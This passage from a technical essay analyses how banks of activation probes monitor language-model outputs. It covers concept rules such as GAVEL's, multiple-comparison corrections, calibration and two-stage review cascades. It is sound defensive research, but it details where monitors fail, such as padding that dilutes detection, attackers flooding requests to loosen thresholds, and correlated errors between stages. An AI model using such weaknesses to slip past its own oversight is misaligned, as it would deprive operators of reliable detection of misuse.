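If two probes are identical, the second alarm adds no evidence. Requiring two alarms makes sense only if they come from probes for concepts that rarely occur together in harmless text.

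Rules that name the required concepts work far better. GAVEL uses nine, each for one kind of misuse. Its phishing rule raises an alarm if the model is creating content and the conversation also contains an instruction to click a link, an instruction to provide something, or personal information. Its rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. The taxation detector should fire on every ordinary conversation about taxes, so an alarm on that concept alone would be useless.

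Suppose each of the 23 concepts appears in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the others. At least one concept would then appear in 69% of these conversations, but the nine rules together would raise an alarm on at most 2.5%.

Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a tutoring conversation about database queries in which the assistant explains how to group and rank salaries. Every system they tested except GAVEL flagged it as malicious. GAVEL avoided this false alarm because its rule for database attacks requires both query writing and malformed query syntax.

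### What GAVEL's false alarms show

GAVEL pools by the any-token rule, counting a concept as present if it was active at any token in a window, which in these experiments was usually the whole conversation. Harmless text therefore can't dilute a concept once the monitor has found it. When Rozenfeld and colleagues padded harmful conversations with unrelated chatter, GAVEL still detected at least 86% in every category, while GPT-4, prompted to classify the text, fell to between 0% and 55%. They report only recall for this test, but the false-alarm rate matters too, because padding gives the detectors more chances to find a concept by mistake.

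False-alarm rates in the main comparison were between 0% and 2%, measured on 500 harmless conversations per category that resembled the misuse. Other tables in the paper give higher rates. For shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in an experiment that tested which activations to use. For racist content, the rates are 0%, 2% and 9%. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

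GAVEL flagged more ordinary conversations than a classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse. It flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of instruction-style chats, and 0.8% from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, while the classifier flagged 3% and 0%. GAVEL's rules helped most with harmless conversations that resembled misuse. The classifier flagged 35% of those that resembled phishing, and GAVEL flagged almost none.

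Rozenfeld and colleagues don't say whether the 8.8% false-alarm rate counts every conversation flagged by at least one of the nine rules. If it does, and the rules' false alarms are independent, the average rule has a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

A common concept can weaken a rule in this way. If half of all harmless conversations involve creating content, and each of the phishing rule's other three concepts appears in 5%, the rule fires on 7% of harmless conversations. Users of instruction-style chats often ask for essays and emails, which may explain the gap between the two collections, but this is a guess without a breakdown by rule.

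A wide window makes this worse because the required concepts can appear far apart. A user might ask for a cover letter in the first turn and mention a home address in the twelfth. If two concepts occur independently and a longer conversation raises the chance of each from 5% to 30%, the chance of both rises from 0.25% to 9%. Requiring the concepts to appear in the same turn would prevent many of these coincidences but would miss misuse that unfolds gradually, such as a romance scam that builds trust over many messages before asking for money.

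### Adding the scores

Rules that count alarms discard how strong each score was. A weighted sum keeps this information:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the response score of probe $k$ and $a_k$ is its weight. The table compares three rules for two probes with independent, normally distributed scores. Each rule's thresholds give false alarms on 1% of ordinary harmless responses, and the sum weights both probes equally.

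| Response | Either fires | Both fire | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts 2 deviations higher | 49% | 58% | 69% |
| One concept 3 deviations higher, the other ordinary | 67% | 10% | 42% |

The sum does best when both concepts are moderately elevated, because neither score has to be high on its own. In the last row, where the response shows only one of the concepts, the choice of rule depends on whether that concept is enough to make the response harmful. If it is, the percentages are recall, and an operator should let either probe raise the alarm. If it isn't, as with an innocent question about taxes, the percentages are false-alarm rates, and requiring both probes is much safer.

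Requiring several concepts lowers recall, because the rule fails if any detector misses its concept. If each detector finds its concept 90% of the time, independently, a rule that needs three concepts catches 73% of cases. GAVEL recovers some of this loss by letting alternative concepts meet the same requirement, such as any of several instructions to the user. For a harder case, covert advertising in medical advice, the rule required healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role play. It detected 73% of 250 examples and flagged one of 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 detected 24%.

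Rozenfeld and colleagues also score rules that require every concept by taking the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, while the ordinary average is 0.60. Because one missing concept lowers the geometric mean sharply, the score keeps most of the rule's strictness while giving the operator a threshold to adjust. A detector that is only doubtful lowers the score less. If the third probability is 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43.

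Learning the probe weights from data requires labeled harmful examples of the whole behavior, which many operators hoped to avoid by using separate concept probes. Equal weights need no training but count overlapping concepts several times, so five near-identical probes for hostility would outweigh a single probe for weapons.

### Searching the bank after the fact

A probe bank can mislead people even if it never raises an alarm. Suppose an agent does something odd, and an analyst runs 200 probes on the transcript and sorts the scores. The "concealment" probe ranks highest, at 2.7 standard deviations above its average on harmless responses. Only about one harmless response in 290 scores that high on this probe, so the result looks like strong evidence.

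But the analyst would have reported whichever concept scored highest. With 200 independent, normally distributed scores, the highest exceeds 2.7 in half of all harmless responses. Even if overlap makes the 200 probes equivalent to only 51 independent ones, the top concept's score in a typical harmless response is one that its own probe reaches only once in 74 responses.

Concept names can make the error more persuasive. Suppose 20 of the 200 concepts have alarming names, such as deception or revenge, and every concept is equally likely to rank first on harmless text. An alarming concept then ranks first in 10% of harmless responses, and at least one appears in the top five in 41%. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries give analysts many more chance findings to misinterpret. If a dictionary has 10,000 features and each fires on 0.1% of harmless responses, an average of ten of these rarely active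 features will fire on each harmless response.

Combining concepts multiplies the possibilities again. GAVEL's 23 concepts form 253 pairs, and if each concept appears in 20% of harmless conversations, the average conversation contains about ten pairs. An analyst who starts from a strange conversation can nearly always find a combination that seems to explain it. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend describing a specific misuse first, then choosing a few concepts and writing the rule.

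Researchers also have to decide in advance whether a rise in a score, a fall or either will count as a warning. Wang tested a measure of how many directions a model's activations occupy, which researchers generally expect to fall when training damages a model. When the model was trained repeatedly on eight examples, the measure rose instead. A monitor that flagged only falls missed the damage in all three runs, while one that flagged rises detected it within 30 steps. Choosing to flag rises after seeing this result would have made the monitor look better than it was. Wang had committed to testing for both rises and falls before looking at any damaged run, which doubled the number of tests, and labeled a later improvement to the method as post hoc.

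Gao similarly requires that nobody strengthen a claim about a monitor by renaming its target after the experiment. Analysts can still explore a bank of probes. They can treat "concealment" as a hypothesis, write down the probe, pooling rule and threshold, and then test them on new transcripts of the same behavior and on new harmless ones. The named probe exceeds 2.7 on only one in 290 new harmless responses, so a score that high on a new transcript is as strong as the first one appeared to be as evidence of concealment.

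## Corrections for multiple comparisons and their cost in recall

An operator who runs 200 independent probes, each with a 1% false positive rate, flags 87% of harmless responses. The standard statistical corrections for this problem all make it harder for an individual probe to raise an alarm, so they also reduce recall.

The corrections work on p-values rather than scores. The p-value of a score is the probability that a harmless response scores at least that high on the same probe. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises an alarm when its p-value is 0.01 or lower.

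### Five corrections on one list

Suppose five probes score one response, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm on a harmless response. The table gives the probes' p-values and the threshold that each of four corrections sets. The p-values are invented, and were chosen so that the corrections disagree.

| Probe | p-value | Bonferroni | Šidák | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
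| Threats | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Coercion | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| Hostility | 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 |
| Deception | 0.0280 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0250 | 0.0400 |
| Taxation | 0.6000 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Alarms | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm budget by the number of probes, so each of the five probes gets 0.05/5 = 0.01. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, by the same upper bound as for token alarms, however much the probes overlap.

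The Šidák correction solves the any-alarm formula for the rate per probe. With $K$ probes and a budget of $\alpha$, each probe gets

$$\alpha_{\text{probe}} = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/K}$$

The result is 0.0102, just high enough for the coercion probe to raise an alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that can use this formula for detectors running in parallel, and warns that the formula is valid for independent detectors, while Bonferroni is needed under arbitrary dependence. The possible error is small here, because even if the five probes never fired together, the chance of a false alarm would be 5.1% instead of 5%.

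Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each alarm. The $i$th smallest p-value has to satisfy

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha}{K-i+1}$$

and the procedure stops at the first failure. In the example it stops at deception, because 0.028 is above 0.025. To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose that $K_0$ of the concepts are absent from the response. Before the procedure raises its first false alarm, it can have raised at most $K-K_0$ correct ones, so the threshold at that point is at most $\alpha/K_0$. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of the $K_0$ absent concepts has a p-value that low is at most $\alpha$.

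Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among all alarms instead of the chance of any false alarm. Their procedure finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{K}$$

and raises alarms for that probe and every probe with a smaller p-value. A probe can therefore raise an alarm even if it misses its own threshold. If the p-values for coercion and hostility were 0.025 and 0.027, coercion would miss its threshold of 0.02, but hostility would meet its threshold of 0.03, and both would raise alarms.

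Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 method sets the threshold from harmless data. The operator runs all five probes on many harmless responses, keeps the smallest p-value from each response, and finds the value that only 5% of these minima fall at or below. If the probes were independent, this would be the Šidák threshold, 0.0102. Suppose the threats, coercion and hostility probes overlap enough to raise the threshold to 0.016, so that all three raise alarms. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a study of word order across languages, describes this method as the analogue of Bonferroni and mentions a step-down version analogous to Holm. After the three alarms, the step-down version would recompute the threshold for deception and taxation alone. If those two are independent, the new threshold is 0.0253, which is still too low for deception to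 raise an alarm.

The corrections differ less when the operator only needs to know whether to flag a response. Holm's first threshold is the Bonferroni threshold, so the two methods always flag the same responses. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni. This is true for a researcher who wants to know which effects are real, but in a monitor Holm's only advantage is that it can identify more concepts in responses that Bonferroni already flags.

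### Dependence between probes

| Correction | What it limits | What it assumes about the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false alarm | Nothing |
| Šidák | Chance of any false alarm | Independence, or some kinds of positive dependence |
| Holm | Chance of any false alarm | Nothing |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false alarms among alarms | Independence, or a kind of positive dependence |
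| Westfall–Young | Chance of any false alarm | Overlap is the same as in the calibration data |

The positive dependence in the Benjamini–Hochberg row means, roughly, that a high p-value on one harmless test never makes low p-values on the others more likely. A bank with probes for joy and grief could violate this, because text that scores high on one may score low on the other. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, as *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) sets out. The divisor is 2.3 for five probes, and only the threats probe in the example would still raise an alarm. It is 5.9 for 200 probes. If a response has only one elevated concept, that concept's p-value therefore has to meet a stricter threshold than under Bonferroni.

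When the operator uses the Westfall–Young method to name several concepts in a flagged response, the list may include false ones. The calibration responses are entirely harmless, but a response that contains a threat may also raise the score for hostility. The p-value for hostility is then too small, because it compares the response with text that contains neither concept. Holm has the same problem if its p-values come from entirely harmless text. Both methods still maintain the limit on flagging harmless responses.

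Every correction also requires the operator to decide which tests share one limit on false alarms, a set that statisticians call a family. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines it as a set of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". If an alarm from any of 200 probes stops an agent, all 200 belong to the same family. If a fraud team and a weapons team each receive alarms only from their own probes, each team can have its own family, though users then face false alarms from both. The operator has to choose the family before seeing the results. *Online Shift Detection* acknowledges that it fixed its family of eight comparisons after the results were available, so its correction doesn't account for that choice.

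### The cost of 200 probes

The noise model shows how much a correction reduces recall. Suppose each probe's response scores are normally distributed on harmless text, and a harmful response raises one probe's score by 3, 4 or 5 standard deviations. The table gives that probe's recall when Bonferroni limits the whole bank to a 1% chance of any false alarm.

| Probes | Threshold (deviations) | Recall at 3 deviations | Recall at 4 deviations | Recall at 5 deviations |
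|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 3.09 | 46% | 82% | 97% |
| 50 | 3.54 | 29% | 68% | 93% |
| 200 | 3.89 | 19% | 54% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 10% | 40% | 77% |

With 200 probes, each one is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, which puts its threshold at 3.89 standard deviations. A probe then detects a signal of 3 standard deviations only 19% of the time, when noise adds at least 0.89. It detects a signal of 5 standard deviations 87% of the time, missing it only when noise subtracts more than 1.11.

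The first few added probes raise the threshold the most. Going from one probe to ten raises it by 0.76 deviations, while going from 200 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.37. An operator who already runs 200 probes would gain little recall by removing a few dozen. A better probe helps much more. With 200 probes, raising the signal from 3 deviations to 4 increases recall from 19% to 54%, a larger gain than cutting the bank to ten probes would give.

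Switching from the Bonferroni correction to Šidák barely improves recall. With 200 probes, it raises the allowed false-positive rate per probe from 0.005% to 0.00503%, which lowers the threshold by about a thousandth of a standard deviation.

### Unequal budgets

Bonferroni allows unequal shares, as long as they add up to no more than the total budget. An operator who cares most about five concepts, such as biological weapons or an agent copying itself to another server, could give them half of the 1% budget and split the rest among the other 195.

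| Probes | False-alarm rate per probe | Threshold | Recall at 3 deviations | Recall at 5 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, equal shares | 0.005% | 3.89 | 19% | 87% |
| Five priority concepts | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 97% |
| Other 195 concepts | 0.0026% | 4.05 | 15% | 83% |

The five priority probes perform as they would in a bank of ten. The others lose only about four percentage points of recall, because their thresholds were already far into the tail, where halving the false-alarm rate raises the threshold by only 0.16 standard deviations.

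Giving priority probes a larger share of the false-alarm budget is the easiest way to protect recall on important concepts, and it needs no new data or training. But the operator has to set the shares before looking at the traffic under test, because moving the budget to whichever concept looks suspicious there would bring back the problem of searching the probe bank after the fact. The priority probes will raise about half of the false alarms, so reviewers of those concepts should expect more.

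### False discoveries within one response

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure raises its p-value threshold with each additional low p-value, but on a harmless response it limits the same error rate as Bonferroni, the chance of at least one alarm. The procedure controls the expected share of alarms that are false. Every alarm on a harmless response is false, so this share is 100% if there are any alarms and 0% if there are none, and its expected value is the chance of at least one alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that the two error rates are equal when there is nothing to find.

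Most responses are harmless, so this situation is by far the most common for a monitor. When a harmful response raises the score for only one concept, Benjamini–Hochberg usually applies a threshold of $\alpha/K$ to it, the same as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg helps more when harm raises many scores together. Suppose ten of 200 independent probes each score 3 standard deviations higher. At $\alpha = 0.01$, Bonferroni detects at least one of the ten in 87% of such responses, and Benjamini–Hochberg in about 89%. Benjamini–Hochberg would also identify more of the ten concepts, which may help a reviewer but hardly changes which responses get flagged.

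### False discoveries across a day's traffic

The procedure is more useful when each test covers a response instead of a concept. The operator gives every response in a day's traffic a single p-value, either from one probe or from the whole bank, and applies the procedure to the list. Limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged responses to 10% keeps precision at or above 90% on average.

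The table shows roughly what happens at a 10% limit when one probe scores 10,000 independent responses and the harmful ones score 5 standard deviations higher than the rest.

| Harmful responses that day | Threshold (deviations) | Recall | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.07 | 97% | 11 |
| 10 | 3.72 | 90% | 1 |
| 0 | usually 4.26 | – | 0.1 |

With a fixed 1% threshold, the operator would get about 100 false alarms every day. Precision would be about 50% on the day with 100 harmful responses and 9% on the day with ten. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes stricter as harmful responses become rarer, and on a day with no harmful responses, the chance of any false alarm is 10%.

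Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, recommend this kind of control for cases such as fraud detection, where someone has to investigate every flagged transaction. The p-values depend on each other because they all come from comparisons with the same calibration set of harmless examples. If that set has unusually low scores, every new response looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of the positive kind that the procedure tolerates, provided that the harmless responses are independent of one another and of the calibration set. The proof doesn't cover 200 probes on one response, because their scores are computed from the same text and so depend on each other. Fifty responses from one long conversation would also violate its conditions.

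Other ways of combining p-values do fail when the p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains anything unusual. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many new examples as calibration examples, the method's false-positive rate is about 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

Controlling precision across a day has several drawbacks for monitoring:

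- The procedure needs the whole list before it can set the threshold, so it can't stop an agent in the middle of a task.
- Obvious cases loosen the threshold for everything else. An attacker who sends hundreds of blatant requests can cause more false alarms on other users' responses.
- The 90% applies to the day's alarms as a whole. If 90 correct alarms concern spam and ten false ones concern deception, overall precision is 90%, but every deception alarm is wrong.
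- The guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for most individual sets. For 90% confidence with 1,000 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

### How small a p-value can get

An operator who doesn't know the distribution of harmless scores has to estimate p-values by ranking. If $r$ of $m$ harmless calibration responses score at least as high as the new response, its p-value is

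$$p = \frac{r+1}{m+1}$$

Even a response that outscores every calibration example gets a p-value of $1/(m+1)$. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most $\alpha/K$, so the operator needs

$$m \ge \frac{K}{\alpha} - 1$$

With 200 probes and a 1% false-alarm budget, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005, and a p-value that small requires at least 19,999 harmless responses for calibration. With only 5,000, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.0002, four times the threshold. No response could then trigger an alarm, however extreme its scores, so recall would be zero.

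All 200 probes can use the same 19,999 responses, but with that many, the false-alarm rate stays within budget only on average over possible calibration sets. For 95% confidence in a single probe's threshold, the rank rule for whole transcripts requires about 59,900 responses. With unequal budgets, a priority probe with a rate of 0.1% needs only 999 responses for the average guarantee, while each of the other 195 needs 38,999.

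The requirement for a day's traffic depends on how much there is to find. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, show that Benjamini–Hochberg with ranked p-values performs about as well as it would with exact ones when the calibration set has roughly

$$\frac{N}{\alpha\,\max(1,k)}$$

examples, where $N$ is the number of tests and $k$ the number of detectable cases. For 10,000 responses and a 10% limit, that is about 1,000 examples if 100 harmful responses are detectable, 10,000 if ten are, and 100,000 if only one is. With 999 examples, the smallest p-value is 0.001, and the procedure raises no alarms at all unless at least 100 responses tie for it. On a day with ten harmful responses, about 20 would, counting the harmless ones that outscore the calibration set by chance. The monitor would miss all ten.

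An operator can avoid the limit by assuming that harmless scores are normally distributed and calculating p-values from the formula. But these p-values depend on the tail of the distribution, where the assumption is least reliable. Suppose one harmless response in 1,000 contains a striking word that pushes a probe far above its threshold. The probe's actual false-alarm rate is then about 0.1% instead of 0.005%. If all 200 probes react this way, each to a different word, the bank flags 19% of harmless responses instead of 1%.

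Inaccurate p-values can affect even small corrections. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning in different languages, corrected for six tests, so it needed p-values that were accurate at one sixth of 5%, or 0.83%. Simulations showed that its p-values were slightly too small at that level, so the study multiplied them all by 1.3 before applying Holm. The simulated error rate was still 0.92%, though this was within simulation error of the 0.83% target. A bank of 200 probes with a 1% budget needs accuracy at a level more than 150 times lower.

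### Calibrating the highest score in the bank

The Westfall–Young approach can avoid both the enormous calibration set and the assumption of normality, if the operator applies it to standardized scores instead of ranked p-values:

1. On one set of harmless responses, compute the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each probe's response score.
2. On a second set, compute the standardized scores and keep only the highest one for each response:

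$$M = \max_k \frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

3. Set a threshold for $M$ with the rank rule used for whole transcripts.

The bank now produces one number per response, so 299 responses in the second set are enough to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence. An operator who runs the bank on whole transcripts can do the same by keeping one maximum per harmless transcript, taken over all tokens and probes.

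The threshold also reflects the real overlap between probes. If that overlap stays the same at higher thresholds, the earlier bank of 200 probes would still behave like 51 independent ones.

| Method | Harmless responses | Typical threshold | Recall at 3 deviations | Recall at 5 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni with ranked p-values | 19,999 | 3.89 | 19% | 87% |
| Highest standardized score | 299 | 3.83 | 20% | 88% |
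| Highest standardized score | 10,000 | 3.59 | 28% | 92% |

With 299 responses, the method mostly saves data. Its safety margin cancels nearly all the recall gained from the overlap, and recovering it requires the larger calibration set. The gain may also be smaller than the table shows, because correlated scores can become less likely to cross the threshold together as it rises.

A single probe that scores very high on some harmless responses can force up the threshold for the whole bank. If one probe reaches 8 standard deviations on 2% of harmless responses, the threshold for all 200 has to rise to about 8. The operator can check which probe produced each of the highest scores, then retrain or remove the one that produced the most. The operator can also scale each probe by a high percentile of its harmless scores, such as the 99th, so that a heavy tail reduces only that probe's sensitivity.

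Converting every score to a ranked p-value before taking the most extreme one would treat the probes more evenly, but it would also bring back the resolution limit. With 1,000 responses in the first set, about 18% of new harmless responses would outscore all of them on at least one of 200 independent probes. They would all tie at the smallest possible p-value, so the operator couldn't set a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless responses.

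### What studies have measured

Few researchers have measured how much recall these corrections lose on probes, so most evidence comes from smaller families of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair, which makes six tests. At 5% per test, at least one false difference appeared in 19.2% of simulations, whereas six independent tests would produce one in 26.5%. The six overlapping tests therefore behaved like about four independent ones. Bonferroni correction for all six reduced the rate to 4.2%, only slightly below the 5% limit it is designed to meet.

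von der Malsburg and Angele (2015), in *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements*, simulated reading experiments with four overlapping measures of how long people look at a word. Without a correction, false positives rose to what they considered unacceptable levels. Bonferroni kept them in check with only a moderate loss of power, the statistical term for recall, and Holm made almost no difference. They also tested the informal rule of believing an effect only if two measures show it. The rule performed poorly and could fail completely when the effect appeared in only one measure, the same weakness as requiring two probes to fire.

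The closest evidence to a probe bank comes from *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Diffusion language models start with a blank response and fill in its words over many steps. The researchers used three internal signals to detect attacks: the balance between refusal and compliance words before the model fills in anything, and two measures of how quickly its predictions change afterwards. They flagged a request if any signal raised an alarm. With each signal's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate was about 14%, almost exactly what would be expected if the signals' false alarms were independent.

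The table shows recall for the model Dream-7B. The PAD and DIJA attacks hide a harmful request in a template, while anchoring inserts harmful text partway through generation. The first column of results uses the best signal for each attack, which an operator would not know in advance.

| Attack | Best single signal, 5% false alarms | All three, corrected to 5% | All three, corrected to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
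| Direct harmful request | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| PAD | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| Anchoring | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| DIJA | 63% | 56% | 70% |

Before the correction, the three signals together detected at least 78% of attacks of each kind, with a 14% false-alarm rate. Lowering that rate to 5% therefore cut recall on DIJA by at least 22 points. Recall on direct requests was 78% after the correction, and may have been higher before it. The combination is still worth using, because each signal alone detected at most 26% of at least one kind of attack.

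On LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, the best signal for PAD detected only 24% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the corrected combination detected 14%. The signal generally ranked attacks above harmless requests (AUROC 0.90), but the highest harmless scores overlapped with many attack scores. A correction lowers recall most in such cases, because it moves the threshold further into the overlap.

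Bach and colleagues then took the highest of the three signals' standardized scores and calibrated it as a single statistic. They compared this method with the Bonferroni correction at a 10% false-alarm limit, mainly on the attacks that Bonferroni handled worst.

| Model and attack | Bonferroni | Highest standardized score | Sum of scores | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
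| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

Calibrating the highest score always matched or beat Bonferroni, but never by more than 2.5 points. Bonferroni's actual false-alarm rate was already between 8.7% and 9.3%, so it left little of the allowed rate unused. Removing this slack still left recall on the LLaDA attacks below 30%, which contradicts Bach and colleagues' conclusion that the Bonferroni bound largely explains the gap between AUROC and recall. The large gains came from learning how to weight the signals, which required labeled attacks and reduced recall on Dream-7B. Calibrating the highest score may help more with 200 overlapping probes, since they could leave far more slack than three nearly independent signals.

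Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, studied detectors that compare each day's data with a reference set and raise an alarm if the data has changed. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms over 30 simulated days but also reduced sensitivity. The appendix doesn't support either claim. Each of the three detectors with a corrected version raised the same number of false alarms with and without the correction at every sample size, and the appendix gives no sensitivity figures for the corrected versions.

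Other details suggest that the correction didn't work as intended. Singh gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Two detectors estimate p-values from 100 reshufflings of the data, so a correctly ranked p-value can't fall below 1/101, or 0.0099. That is above both thresholds, so the corrected versions should never have raised an alarm. If the third detector tested 14 independent features at 5% each, it should have raised false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days without a correction. It averaged 0.4 or fewer, so its standard version may already have included a correction. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how much Bonferroni reduces recall.

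Even after correction, a search over many windows can be more sensitive than a single test. Sander and colleagues look for watermarked passages by testing windows of several lengths. A 12,000-token document has about 960 windows, so they multiply the smallest p-value by 960, and then by 3 because they also try two other search strategies. After this correction, the search still clearly detected a 400-token passage in a document of that length, while a single test on the whole text stopped detecting it beyond about 4,000 tokens. The search failed when they split the 400 tokens into five fragments in an 8,000-token document, because the evidence in each fragment was too weak to remain significant after the correction.

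### When an alarm only starts a cheap review

Some operators may object that these corrections solve the wrong problem. One false published finding may mislead a whole scientific field, but a monitor's false alarm may only send a response to a second classifier for a fraction of a cent. The operator's cost then depends on the number of reviews, and the first false alarm costs no more than any later one. On this view, preventing cheap reviews isn't worth losing most of the recall for a 3-deviation signal.

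A 1% limit may indeed be far too strict. The Anthropic probe described earlier sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. But the number of reviews still depends on the number of probes. The table compares three policies for 200 independent probes and 10,000 harmless responses a day. Recall counts only alarms from the probe for the concept that is present.

| Policy | Harmless responses reviewed | Recall at 3 deviations | Recall at 5 deviations |
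|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 1% budget | 100 | 19% | 87% |
| Bonferroni, 10% budget | 950 | 39% | 96% |
| 1% per probe, no correction | 8,660 | 75% | 99.6% |

Without a correction, the operator reviews about 87% of the traffic. The bank flags about 97% of responses with a 3-deviation signal, counting chance alarms from the other 199 probes, but reviewing a random 87% of the traffic would catch 87% of those responses without any probes. An operator who can review nearly every response could review all of them and wouldn't need the bank.

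Each extra detection also takes more reviews as the budget grows. Suppose that ten harmful responses with a 3-deviation signal arrive each day. Increasing the budget from 1% to 10% catches about two more of them for 850 extra reviews, or roughly 430 reviews each. Dropping the correction catches another 3.6 for 7,700 more reviews, or about 2,100 each. An operator can choose the budget by weighing these extra reviews against the harm that a missed response would cause.

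The Bonferroni correction limits the average number of false alarms per response as well as the chance of any false alarm, however much the probes overlap, so it suits this calculation better than its reputation suggests. The average is the right measure if a separate reviewer checks each concept. If one reviewer opens each flagged response once, the right measure is the any-alarm rate, and the operator can use the overlap between probes to lower the thresholds. In the bank where 200 probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, together flag 40% of harmless responses, 10,000 harmless responses lead to 4,000 reviews if each flagged response is reviewed once and 20,000 if each alarm is reviewed separately.

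## Second-stage review of flagged transcripts

An operator can set a low threshold for the probe and have a stronger classifier or a person examine only the flagged responses. This arrangement, called a cascade, is an alternative to raising the threshold until few harmless responses cross it.

### One million responses

Suppose 100 of a million responses show the target behavior. The probe detects 90% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. A second classifier examines everything the probe flags and keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones.

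| | With the behavior | Harmless | Share with the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| After the second classifier | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The overall false-alarm rate is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The operator could reach the same rate by raising the probe's threshold, but would lose far more recall. In the noise model, a probe with 90% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate has 36% recall at 0.05%. It would catch 36 cases instead of 81, with the same 500 false alarms.

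Even so, six of every seven final alarms are wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, gives a formula for the precision of a cascade whose stages err independently:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{O\,\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}{1+O\,\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}$$

Here $O$ is the odds that a response shows the behavior before any screening, about 1 to 10,000. Each $\Lambda$ is a stage's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. This ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18 for the probe and 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the second classifier. Together the two stages multiply the odds by 1,620, to 0.162, which gives a precision of 14%. If the behavior were ten times rarer, precision would be 1.6%.

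A recall of 90% may also be optimistic. Gao measured a recall of 64% on high-stakes inputs at the 5% setting, and at that recall the cascade would catch 58 cases at 10% precision.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

A harmless passage that misleads the probe, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, may also mislead the second classifier. If that classifier keeps 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,000 harmless responses remain alongside the 81 real cases, and precision falls to 0.8%. A modest overlap in errors is enough to cause this, since a classifier that repeats the probe's mistake on 19% of the false alarms and judges the rest independently keeps about 20% of them overall.

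A cascade can also benefit when its stages make different errors. In their 2025 work on cost-effective classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues screened prompts for their largest classifier with ones that need less compute. The two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the largest classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. Suppose the large classifier alone detects 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the first stage discards half of the harmless prompts that the large classifier would flag, but only 1% of the harmful ones, the cascade detects about 94% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

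Cunningham and colleagues later compared how different classifiers ranked exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. This suggests that a probe and a classifier tend to miss different harmful exchanges. But precision depends mainly on whether they wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges, which the comparison doesn't show.

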